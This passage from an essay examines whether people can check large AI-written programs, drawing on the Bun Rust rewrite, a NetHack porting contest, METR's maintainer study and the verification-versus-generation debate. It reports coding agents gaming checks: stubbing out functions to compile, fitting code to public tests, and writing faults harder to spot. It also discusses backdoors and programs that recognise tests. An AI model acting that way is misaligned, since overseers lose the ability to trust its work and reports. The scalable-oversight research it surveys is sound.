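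The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and that seems fair for most everyday work. The shortcuts are risky because a model can learn to satisfy them without doing the work properly, as Wen's trained model did with simple tests.

The interviews show what developers say they do, but not how many faults they miss. Two sets of measurements give some idea. The reviewers in Kemerer and Paulk's data found more than half of the defects in programs they had written themselves. Wen and colleagues' students declined to approve about 70% of the untrained model's faulty programs and 52% of the trained model's. Both percentages are generous because they count "unsure" as a refusal. Neither group reviewed an unfamiliar system as large as those Dhanorkar's developers described, and even those developers mostly gave their agents small tasks.

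Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that such code is harder to review than code written by a colleague. Programmers who change an unfamiliar system by hand have to understand it first, or their change probably won't work. But when an AI-written change already passes the automatic tests, reviewers can approve it in the mistaken belief that they understand it.

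People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Spinellis cites research showing that the least competent people overestimated their competence, and that people thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers much better than they did. He expects the same to happen with algorithms and software designs, and thinks junior programmers are most at risk.

He also believes that faults in AI-written code are harder to spot. Human programmers make many kinds of mistakes, such as losing focus or misreading a requirement, and a reviewer who thinks differently will often notice them. A language model writes whatever is most likely to come next, so its faulty code tends to look like correct code. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, so they check less.

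Spinellis draws these conclusions from general psychology, not from tests of code reviewers. Wen's results only partly fit his view. Before training rewarded the model for passing simple tests, it also wrote programs by predicting what was likely to come next, and people still rejected most of the faulty ones. Its faults became much harder to spot only after that training.

People can also hide faults from reviewers. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a computer he was testing took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the project for about two years, become one of its maintainers, and then added the backdoor. Several Linux distributions had already accepted the backdoored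 code into their test versions.

Freund was measuring speed, not reviewing code, and he might have missed a backdoor that caused no delay. The project depended on very few volunteers, so the case is better evidence about understaffed review than about what a well-staffed team would catch. It does show that a record of good work can lead people to trust a later change that they shouldn't. A coding agent builds the same kind of record with every change that turns out well.

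### Would more time, expertise or pay help?

Someone could reasonably object that most of this evidence comes from people in a hurry, and that well-paid experts with plenty of time would do much better.

The objection is largely right about the reading questions. A 3,700-word passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and Wen's freelancers had three minutes. The researchers got their correct answers from people who had no time limit, so they assumed that more time solves the problem. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would still make mistakes with unlimited time.

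The programmers were less obviously rushed. At about ten tokens a line, a program of 384 tokens is roughly 40 lines long, so reading it in ten minutes is a pace of 240 lines an hour. That is not far above the 200 that Kemerer and Paulk found effective, though algorithmic puzzles are denser than most code. These evaluators still approved 30% of the faulty programs the model wrote before RLHF.

The researchers paid programmers $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and only $1 for a wrong one. They started with 20 programmers and kept ten after removing those who cheated or were careless. They did not compare different pay rates or skill levels, and they list the evaluators' ability as an open question. Higher pay would probably make reviewers more attentive, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for.

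There is better evidence that expertise helps. Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that the trial users had not reported. Yet the experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts, partly because agents wrote more than the developers could read. Even the best experts would, by definition, fall short in evaluating a superhuman output.

Better evaluators would also improve the model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model learned to be correct more often, so an extra hour of careful checking improves later outputs as well as the one under review.

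Developers could afford this for short outputs. Spending an hour on each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would take 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of work for one person, and cost $3.3 million at $100 an hour. At the same rate, the 660 million hours of reading needed for million-line programs would cost $66 billion.

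## Whether tests can replace reading the code

The standard view among programmers, according to Bau's *Hunting Zombies* (2026), is that nobody needs to read a million lines of code if the program passes good tests. Paul Dix, founder of the database company InfluxDB, holds a strong version of this view. He argues that with a verification system and proper direction, AI can keep refining a highly complex program "until it just works" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

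If Dix is right, the 5,000 hours it takes to read a million lines matter much less, because a computer can run thousands of tests in the time a person needs to read a few pages. He was writing about Bun, which is probably the closest program in real use to the million-line program.

### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program has finished with it. Mistakes in this caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, turns source code into a program a computer can run, and it rejects many such mistakes.

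*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translated Bun from 535,496 lines of Zig into about a million lines of Rust in 11 days while Sumner supervised. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year. At Anthropic's public prices, the AI translation would have cost around $165,000. Sumner has an interest in the rewrite looking good, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

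He couldn't have read all of it. If he had read day and night for 11 days at 200 lines an hour, he would have covered about 53,000 lines, or 5% of the total. He says he read a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig, but he relied mostly on a process:

1. He and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448.
2. One agent translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes in the result.
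3. The agents worked through the compiler's error messages, about 16,000 of which appeared at one stage.
4. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed.

The team had written the tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they did not depend on Zig. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he confirmed by hand that they were running.

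That was worth confirming because the agents had already taken a shortcut. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also began writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

### Kelley's objection

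Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, points out in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the same tests had failed to catch the bugs that made Sumner want a rewrite. "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" he asks. He thinks projects get rid of bugs mainly by having engineers put time into finding them.

Kelley isn't neutral, since he had fallen out with Bun's team long before the rewrite, but Sumner's own figures support him on this point. By July, Sumner had counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed. The tests had not stopped any from reaching users.

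Two features of the rewrite partly answer Kelley. The tests only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, and the Rust compiler dealt with many of the memory mistakes that the tests had missed, though about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows operations it can't check. But this doesn't help with features that the tests cover badly, because the tests would still pass if an agent broke one of those in translation.

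AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the rewrite as careful engineering, citing the translation guide, the trial run and the reviewing agents. The description is fair, but we can't judge how much the tests cover from how carefully the code was written.

Sumner did reply to a different accusation from Kelley, that he had implied the team fuzzed its Zig code when the team had told Kelley it wasn't fuzzing anything. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. On the forum Hacker News, Sumner linked to evidence of the fuzzing. Commenters said the fuzzer was added in November 2025, shortly before the two teams stopped talking, so both men may have been telling the truth. One commenter complained that Sumner had answered none of Kelley's other points.

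### A late release and 19 known regressions

Sumner merged the Rust code into Bun's main code base on 14 May. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using it on 17 June, and according to Sumner "barely anyone noticed". Willison found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, so the rewrite was running on customers' machines.

Prisma, a database company that Sumner quotes as a satisfied customer, tested the Rust version against a known memory leak. The old version was using more than 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds of the test. The Rust version ran for 4,096 rounds and never used more than about 118 megabytes.

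The public release, version 1.4, took much longer than the rewrite. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the release dates that Sumner and the Bun account announced and missed, starting with 7 July. The release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the previous one.

Meanwhile, agents were proposing changes faster than the team could deal with them. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's AI bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. A pull request is a proposed code change submitted for review before it is merged. By mid-August, Piirainen found more than 5,000 open in the whole project. This backlog doesn't show that the Rust code was bad. Lockwood also doubts that $165,000 was the real cost, since agents and Anthropic staff kept working on the code for months after the 11 days.

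Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig code checked an assumption with an instruction that also added a file to a list. The agents translated it into a Rust check that the compiler removes, along with everything inside it, from the version released to users. The feature therefore worked in the developers' debugging version but failed in the released one.

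In another case, an agent left a temporary value in the code. That value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects.

Nineteen regressions is a low number for a million lines, but it includes only those found by early July, before the stable release. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026) claims fixes for over 2,900 issues, and *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) adds 202 two weeks later. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a summary of changes in the week of the merge, reports 36 patched security issues. It isn't clear how many of these issues the rewrite caused, because Bun already had plenty of bugs.

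Bun also had an older version to copy, which settled what counted as correct. Most new software doesn't have one. A company that asks a model for an entirely new payroll system, for example, has nothing to compare it with. Dix thinks people who bring this up are underselling the achievement, and perhaps they are underselling the engineering, but the older version still made the result easier to check.

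### A pony, a zombie and two ports

Even when a program is meant to copy an existing one, it can pass its tests for the wrong reason. Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, found a clear case in a contest to port the computer game NetHack from C to JavaScript. Programmers have been extending NetHack for four decades, and its code runs to 442,901 lines.

The contest uses 88 recorded games, each a fixed sequence of keystrokes. After every key, a port should draw the same screen of text characters as the original. There are about 22,000 screens to match. Contestants can see half of the games. The other half are held-out tests, meaning tests that the program's author, human or AI, has not seen. The scoring system also tracks each port's random numbers, which the game uses as dice.

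In one of the public games, a knight's pony bites a kobold zombie. The game displays a message that the zombie is destroyed, and the letter Z disappears from the map. Two AI-written ports, Xeophon and Lockwo, draw these screens perfectly.

Lockwo computes the fight. It rolls for damage, subtracts the result from the zombie's hit points (how much damage it can take) and removes the zombie when they fall below one. It then raises the pony's maximum hit points as a reward for the kill.

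Xeophon's code first checks whether the attacker is a saddled pony. If it is, the program announces the bite, rolls the dice, ignores the damage, announces that the zombie is destroyed and deletes it from the list of monsters. Bau points out that the program rolls the dice only to keep its sequence of random numbers in step with the original.

The difference shows up in numbers that never appear on these screens:

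| After the bite | Original game | Lockwo | Xeophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony's hit points, current/maximum | 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/7 |
| Zombie's hit points when it disappears | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

An error like this can affect the game much later. If the pony recovered fully and then took seven points of damage, it would survive in the original and die in Xeophon's port.

On 14 July Xeophon led the contest's category for AI agents, with a nearly perfect score on the public games but a far lower one on the secret games. Lockwo, in fourth place, had far fewer points on the public games but a much smaller drop on the secret ones. Xeophon's agent had evidently fitted much of its code to the public games, as the model in Wen and colleagues' study fitted its code to two easy tests. Anyone who chose the port at the top of the table would have chosen Xeophon's.

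Tests on held-out games showed that something was wrong with Xeophon, but not where. Such tests can also miss errors, because they too compare only what the player sees and the random numbers. In one of these games, Xeophon put a monster three squares from its correct position. The monster stayed in the dark for 60 keystrokes, so the mistake did not show on the screens.

Owen Lockwood, who built Lockwo (and is not the Lockwood who looked into Bun), had given his agent a different target, which was to match the original game's hidden state. He modified the original to record hidden facts after every keystroke, including each monster's position, hit points and tameness, and had the port record the same facts. Another program compared the two records and stopped at the first difference. It reported the keystroke, the monster, both values and the nearby part of the original code, so the agent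 could see what to fix. Xeophon would have failed this comparison when its zombie disappeared with two hit points left.

This is only one contest, and Lockwood's method also differed in other ways. He organised the work around the original's functions, gave the agent their source code, and rejected changes that broke earlier work. Some of his advantage on the secret games may come from those differences. But comparing hidden facts exposes the zombie error, which comparing screens misses.

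### What a clean run of tests proves

Statistics can say how much confidence a set of passed tests should give. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester picks n of those inputs at random. The program will pass every test with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

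(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n runs all pass, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, all n runs would pass less than 5% of the time. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or about 2.996, rounded up. A thousand passing runs give the 0.3% bound from the discussion of the Linux kernel. A hundred give only 3%, and a bound of one in a million takes 3 million runs.

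If Bun's 60,624 Linux tests were a random sample of what users do, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 20,000 uses. With 22 million downloads a month and one use per download, that would still allow about 1,100 failures a month.

The rule of three applies only to randomly sampled tests that weren't used to correct the code. Programmers chose Bun's tests, often because a particular thing had gone wrong before, and the agents kept changing the code until it passed them. The final clean run therefore shows that the code passes those tests, but very little about its failure rate elsewhere.

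Even held-out tests may provide less evidence than their number suggests. The NetHack contest has about 22,000 screens, but they come from 88 games, and screens from the same game aren't independent. A single early error can make every later screen wrong, and a game without a pony doesn't test how ponies fight. Counting games makes more sense. A port that reproduced all 44 secret games perfectly could still fail in up to 7% of similar games.

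The word "similar" matters because tests, like years of use, are evidence only about the conditions they cover and the failures they can reveal. A payroll program's clean run on a thousand randomly chosen employees in France is no evidence that its results are right for employees in Japan, and thousands of correct screens in a game don't show that the game is tracking hit points correctly.

An attacker can also look for the inputs that random testing is least likely to reach. Suppose a program contains a backdoor that opens for a single 64-bit password. Trying every password at a billion a second would take about 585 years. The 3/n bound would still be correct, because the program almost never fails on random inputs, but anyone who knew the password could still use the backdoor.

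If a program behaves differently during a test, more tests of the same kind won't show the difference. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had found the problem by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

A program could recognise tests in a similar way, perhaps from invented customer names or from the software that runs the tests. A program can also behave differently in tests by accident, as with the Bun feature that worked in the debugging version but not in the one that users received. Testers can reduce the risk by testing the exact version they will release, making the tests look like ordinary use, and monitoring the program after release. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but only for properties that somebody has stated precisely.

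### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

For small changes, researchers can measure what experts notice that tests miss. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study of code changes from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark gives AI agents 500 real problems from open-source projects and grades their solutions with automatic tests.

METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The pull requests came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

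Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR reports each model's approval rate as a share of that 68%. A model with 34% approval, for example, gets a score of 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the automatic tests.

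Some of the rejections were about code quality, such as wordy code or a style that didn't match the project's. These aren't the hidden faults that matter most here, although messy code makes such faults harder to find later. But the maintainers also rejected changes that had passed the tests even though they broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem. The human solutions to these problems changed only about 17 lines on average, so the tests missed faults even in very small pieces of work.

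The study put the AI agents at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human programmer would normally have. The maintainers had to work without their usual automatic checks. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable changes, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems.

The study covered five models that are now old, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). Sumner used a much newer one for Bun. Current models would probably do better, since Claude Opus 4 already had fewer outright test failures than its predecessor and more changes whose only problem was code quality. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the test scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

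The maintainers could notice these problems because they knew the projects well and the changes were short. Reading code can reveal problems that tests miss, but people can't read all of a million-line program.

### Choosing the facts that must hold

Bau thinks people should review less of the code and more of the measurements they take from it. They would decide which facts inside a program have to be true, make the program report them, and arrange the work so that agents find out quickly when one is false. A computer can then check those facts at every step, however long the program is.

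For a payroll system, one such fact might be that the money leaving the company's account always equals the total of wages and taxes. Another might be that the program never deletes a customer's files unless it has checked that customer's identity during the same request. A test of the second fact would catch the backup tool that skips the identity check, even if nobody had read the code for the tool or the deletion function, but only if someone ran the tool with the test switched on.

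Knowing which facts to choose is difficult. Lockwood's comparison covers only the facts he thought to record, and he could be wrong about any of the others. Bau says that reading Xeophon's pony code was useful because it showed which hidden facts mattered, so some reading is still necessary to find out what to measure. But he had to look in the right place among about 130,000 lines.

Lockwood could also take the correct value of every fact from the original game. The designers of a new program have to work out what should be true, which requires a good understanding of how the program works. They could do this for a payroll system, but it would be much harder for a program built on ideas no person had thought of, and harder still if the model had also invented the programming language.

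The method also relies on the program reporting its internal state accurately. An agent willing to fake a screen could also fake a hit-point record. Faking a whole game this way would be difficult, because the false numbers would have to stay consistent over thousands of keystrokes in games the agent had never seen, and computing the fights properly might well be easier. Hiding a backdoor could be easier, since the program might need to misreport only one fact.

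## Whether checking is easier than writing

Choosing facts and checking them saves work only if checking is easier than writing the program correctly. Optimists about supervising superhuman AI generally think it is, while pessimists think it often isn't, or isn't easy enough.

### A thousand hours to write, twelve to review

Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation" in many fields. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and managers can judge an employee's work in far less time than it took to do.

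His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Reviewers can also agree because they share a mistake. Still, the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, and reviewing a paper took about 1% as long as writing it.

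In a later interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said the principle was true "for a lot of tasks that we care about", but he gave exceptions. One is food supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label because buyers can't test them without a laboratory.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, took a stronger position in a 2022 reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks checking is much easier than creating in almost every area of research and engineering, including scientific papers, theories in physics and computer chips. For software, he added the conditions that the reviewer can use the program and that the author clearly explains what they did and why, and writes good tests. A conscientious colleague would meet these conditions, but with the million-line program, the explanation and the tests would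 come from the model whose honesty is in doubt.

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do, and of tasks that are much harder to check. A sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation can make checking easier, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or tests for a programming puzzle.

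Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. The ideal task has solutions that everyone agrees are good, and a check that takes seconds, handles many solutions at once, closely tracks their quality and can rank them. A check that misses hidden faults doesn't closely track quality. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. But a layperson who sees the photos load can't tell from that whether strangers can read their private messages. If Wei is right about training, models should improve fastest at what people can see.

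### What the buyer doesn't know to look for

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that people could not judge the outputs of an AI much smarter than themselves. Such an AI would consider options people never think of, and its outputs would affect a world people only partly understand. If people could foresee every effect of an AI's plan, he wrote, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field. A much smarter AI could also choose outputs that mislead people.

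He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold because they wouldn't know the physics. They could switch the machine on and feel the cold air, but they couldn't learn that way whether the gas inside was poisonous. Similarly, people might confirm that a program does what they wanted without being able to tell whether it is safe.

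Yudkowsky's claim about foresight is too strong for some kinds of output. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, even if no human could have found it. But his main concern is "pivotal acts", actions drastic enough to stop anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. Code falls between proofs and pivotal acts, because its text is fixed and people can test it in isolation, but its effects depend on what they connect it to.

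John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues from everyday purchases in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He says that if he researched an object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He bought it anyway because he didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that customers don't notice. He expects people who delegate research to AI to have the same problem. He also describes a customer who receives a large piece of C code from a contractor. Stating precisely what the code should do could take as much work as writing it, and the customer might not know what they want well enough to try.

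Even a flawed refrigerator is easier to inspect than to build, which gives optimists a fair reply to the claim that checking is harder than making. But evaluators also need checking to be fast enough. If a program takes 50,000 hours to write and 5,000 to review, reviewing is ten times faster than writing but still far too slow for training a model on thousands of examples.

### Certificates and impossible checkers

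Both sides appeal to complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone given them can check them in a split second.

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, extra information that lets a computer confirm the answer quickly. For the question "Does this sudoku have a solution?", a completed grid is a certificate. Formally, there is a checking program V such that the answer to x is yes exactly when V accepts the pair (x, w) for some certificate w. The certificate's length and V's running time can't grow faster than some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube.

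Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for a large class of problems. This is the first piece of evidence on Leike's list.

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that this evidence is circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP would only mean that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Leike's sports example has the same weakness, since people don't watch games they can't follow.

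Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack.

For instance, suppose someone had a perfect checker that could tell whether any program ever prints a certain password. Take any program A, and write a program B that

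1. runs A with its output switched off, and then
2. prints the password.

B prints the password if and only if A stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

Neither result settles what happens when an author writes a program to be easy to check. Rice's theorem rules out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but a reviewer doesn't have to accept every program. One commenter on Wentworth's post points out that if you can't tell whether a program stops, you can send it back and ask for a clearer one. For example, a program with no loops or recursion always stops.

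An automatic checker can be strict in the same way. The Rust compiler rejects some correct programs because it can't confirm that they handle memory safely. Another commenter notes that many websites don't let visitors post HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to confirm that a piece of it is harmless. These sites offer a simpler format that can't do as much damage. Leike would likewise reject code if the model couldn't provide evidence that it worked. He accepts that this would sometimes mean using a slower program even though the faster one worked.

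NP leaves the matter open for a different reason. Certificates for some questions are quick to check, but the author still has to provide one. For example, there is no known quick way to confirm that a number has exactly two prime factors unless the sender includes the primes.

Complexity theory also uses "quick" differently from everyday speech. It counts reading a program as quick because the time grows in proportion to the program's length, but reading a million lines still takes 5,000 hours.

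### A sorted list and a password

Suppose a million-line program sorts a list of a million numbers. To confirm that the result is a sorted version of the original, you need to check that

- no number is larger than the one after it, and
- both lists contain the same numbers, each the same number of times.

Checking that a list of a million numbers is in order takes 999,999 comparisons. To check that the sorted list contains the same numbers as the original, a computer can keep a tally for each distinct number, adding one each time it appears in the original list and subtracting one each time it appears in the sorted list. The contents match if every tally ends at zero. Sorting the list by comparing numbers takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, so checking is easier for the computer. It is easier still for the reviewer, who can write the check in about ten lines and doesn't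 have to read the sorting program.

The reviewer has to remember both conditions. If they checked only the order, a program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 and pass. Alperen Keles, whose earlier post on verification Wei recommends, argues that computers can check only the facts a person chose, and that two people would rarely choose the same ones. For sorting, nearly everyone would agree on which facts to check.

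A successful check shows that one result is correct, but not that the program will always sort correctly. The company could still run the check on every result and reject any that failed, so it would never use a badly sorted list. But the check wouldn't reveal whether the program had also sent a copy of the list to someone else.

Suppose the company wants to know whether the program ever discloses an administrator's password. If someone reports that a certain 20-character username makes the error page display the password, an engineer can check the report in a minute by entering that username, however long the program is.

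Confirming that no username does this is far harder. There are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible usernames of 20 printable characters, too many to try. An engineer might do better by reading the code that handles usernames, but the password could also leak through a backup file or a different page.

A password could even leak without appearing in the program's output. Suppose the login page compares a guess with the password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. Guesses with more correct letters at the start then take slightly longer to fail. An eight-letter password in lower case has about 209 billion possibilities, but an attacker who can measure the delay needs at most 208 guesses, 26 for each letter. A check that searches the output for the password would miss this leak. The company can't require the page to reveal nothing, because every login page reveals whether a guess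 was right, so it has to decide how much the page may reveal and to whom.

The username in the engineer's test is a certificate that the fault exists. The claim that no username reveals the password has no equally obvious certificate, because it covers every username. Computer scientists put questions whose "no" answers have certificates that are quick to check in a class called co-NP, and most believe that some questions in this class have "yes" answers with no short certificate. A proof about the code can sometimes serve as a certificate, and debate between two models could in theory help a judge answer questions that have none.

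Leike's hopes for code are based on this difference. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he suggests having a second language model point out possible bugs in code written by the first, because it is much easier to judge whether a reported bug is real than to find it. OpenAI has since measured how much such help improves human reviews. Heartbleed was much easier to confirm than to find, because once researchers had described it, anyone could test a server by sending it one malformed message.

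Finding faults one at a time doesn't show when to stop looking, though. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes a loop in which an AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI reports another. When the reports end, the program may have no faults left, or the AI may be unable or unwilling to find the rest.

Statistics can help estimate how many ordinary mistakes remain. If one critic finds 40 faults, a second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the second critic found 60% of the first one's faults. If its 30 faults are also 60% of all the faults, there are about 50 in total. The critics have found 46 between them, so about four remain. But this assumes that the critics search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. If both critics tend to miss the same kinds of faults, the estimate will be too low, and a backdoor designed to escape notice may not affect the estimate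 at all.

Leike concedes that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to check. His example is an AI that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling the random numbers used to train it. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would miss the problem in the training code. He also worries about code that might attack the computer it runs on. Reviewers would have to inspect such code without running it, and he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

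For a million-line payroll system, the questions would divide roughly like this:

| Question about the program | A practical way to answer it | Easier than writing the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this input make it crash? | Run it on that input | Yes |
| Did last month's payments add up? | Compare the total with the bank account | Yes |
| Is this reported security hole real? | Try the attack on an isolated copy | Usually |
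| Does it do what the company needs? | Use it and see what is missing | Partly, since some needs go unnoticed |
| Can it send staff data outside the company? | Inspect every part that can reach the network | Only if few parts can |
| Does it contain a backdoor? | Understand the whole program, or prove that it has none | Often not |

### What would change their minds

The commenter who would send unclear programs back also said they would be less optimistic if shown software with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. They had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. Even laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it.

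Another participant replied that people would rarely notice the cases that mattered, so not having seen any is weak evidence. The commenter answered that someone who can't explain a vulnerability can still prove it exists by attacking the system.

That works only if the person has everything the attack requires. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that a US government standard for generating random numbers could contain a backdoor. Whoever chose certain constants in the standard could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. Other experts could confirm that this was possible, but not that anybody had the secret number. The suspicion was arguably reason enough to reject the standard, but the government didn't withdraw it until 2014.

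Pessimists should change their minds if reviewers can reliably find faults that someone has tried to hide. Researchers could have models plant faults in large programs, give reviewers AI assistants, and compare the cost of reviewing each program with the cost of rewriting it. If reviewers kept finding nearly all the faults for a fraction of the cost of rewriting, even as the models writing the code improved, that would be strong evidence against Wentworth's view. If more faults escaped with each new model, Leike's principle would be failing where he most needs it. Wentworth says his view is "very testable" but expensive to test, because it makes weak predictions about many products and each product needs a thorough investigation.

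Experiments with today's models would probably not persuade Yudkowsky, who expects a sufficiently capable AI to hide its intentions until it can defeat its creators. But he also claims that no output can be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it, and a single example would disprove this claim.

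## Using AI critics and code reviewers to help the human judge

Leike suggests that a second model search for bugs while people keep the final decision. This is a simple form of scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them at the task. Its supporters think evaluators can keep pace with better models because their AI assistants will improve too.

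### Training each assistant to help with the next

Leike was working on this idea at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe a procedure they call recursive reward modelling:

1. Train a first model, A₁, with ordinary human feedback on a task that people can judge unaided.
2. Let A₁ help people judge the outputs of a more capable model, A₂, and train A₂ on those judgements.
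3. Let A₂ help people judge A₃, and continue in the same way.

One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to rate it takes so long that people could give very little feedback. Assistants could summarise the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar. These tasks are all easier than writing the novel. For the million-line program, A₁ might explain single functions and point out bugs in them, and people can check this work because the pieces of code are short. People might then use A₁ to help train A₂ to report on whole modules, the separate parts of a program, and use A₂ to judge complete programs written by A₃.

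At every step, helping to judge the work has to be easier than doing it. People do a smaller share of the checking at each step and have to trust the assistants with the rest. Leike and colleagues leave open whether A₁'s mistakes would cause bigger ones in A₂ or the process could correct itself. They think that if the errors stay within limits, one could argue that the whole series is safe, much as in a proof by induction, with a trustworthy assistant at each step producing a trustworthy model at the next.

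In logical notation, a person reviewing a program alone checks a statement of the form ∃x φ(x), which means "there is a program x that passes my inspection". An assistant that raises objections changes the statement to ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), or "there is a program x that passes my inspection whatever objection y the assistant raises". The person only has to judge the objection in front of them. This could help with claims such as "no username reveals the password", but only if the assistant finds a good objection whenever there is one.

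Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose a related method, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a question that is too big to answer directly into smaller questions, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, so it can take on bigger questions in the next round. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person doesn't have to do it millions of times.

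At first the model's answers are random, and the person can only answer questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those, and can then help the person with slightly harder ones.

Nobody has to see the whole problem at any stage. To find out whether a payroll system can send bank details outside the company, a person might ask which parts can reach the network, and then what data each of those parts receives. If every question splits into ten, four rounds produce 10,000 questions, so each could cover just 100 lines of a million-line program, and no one would have to consider more than ten answers at once.

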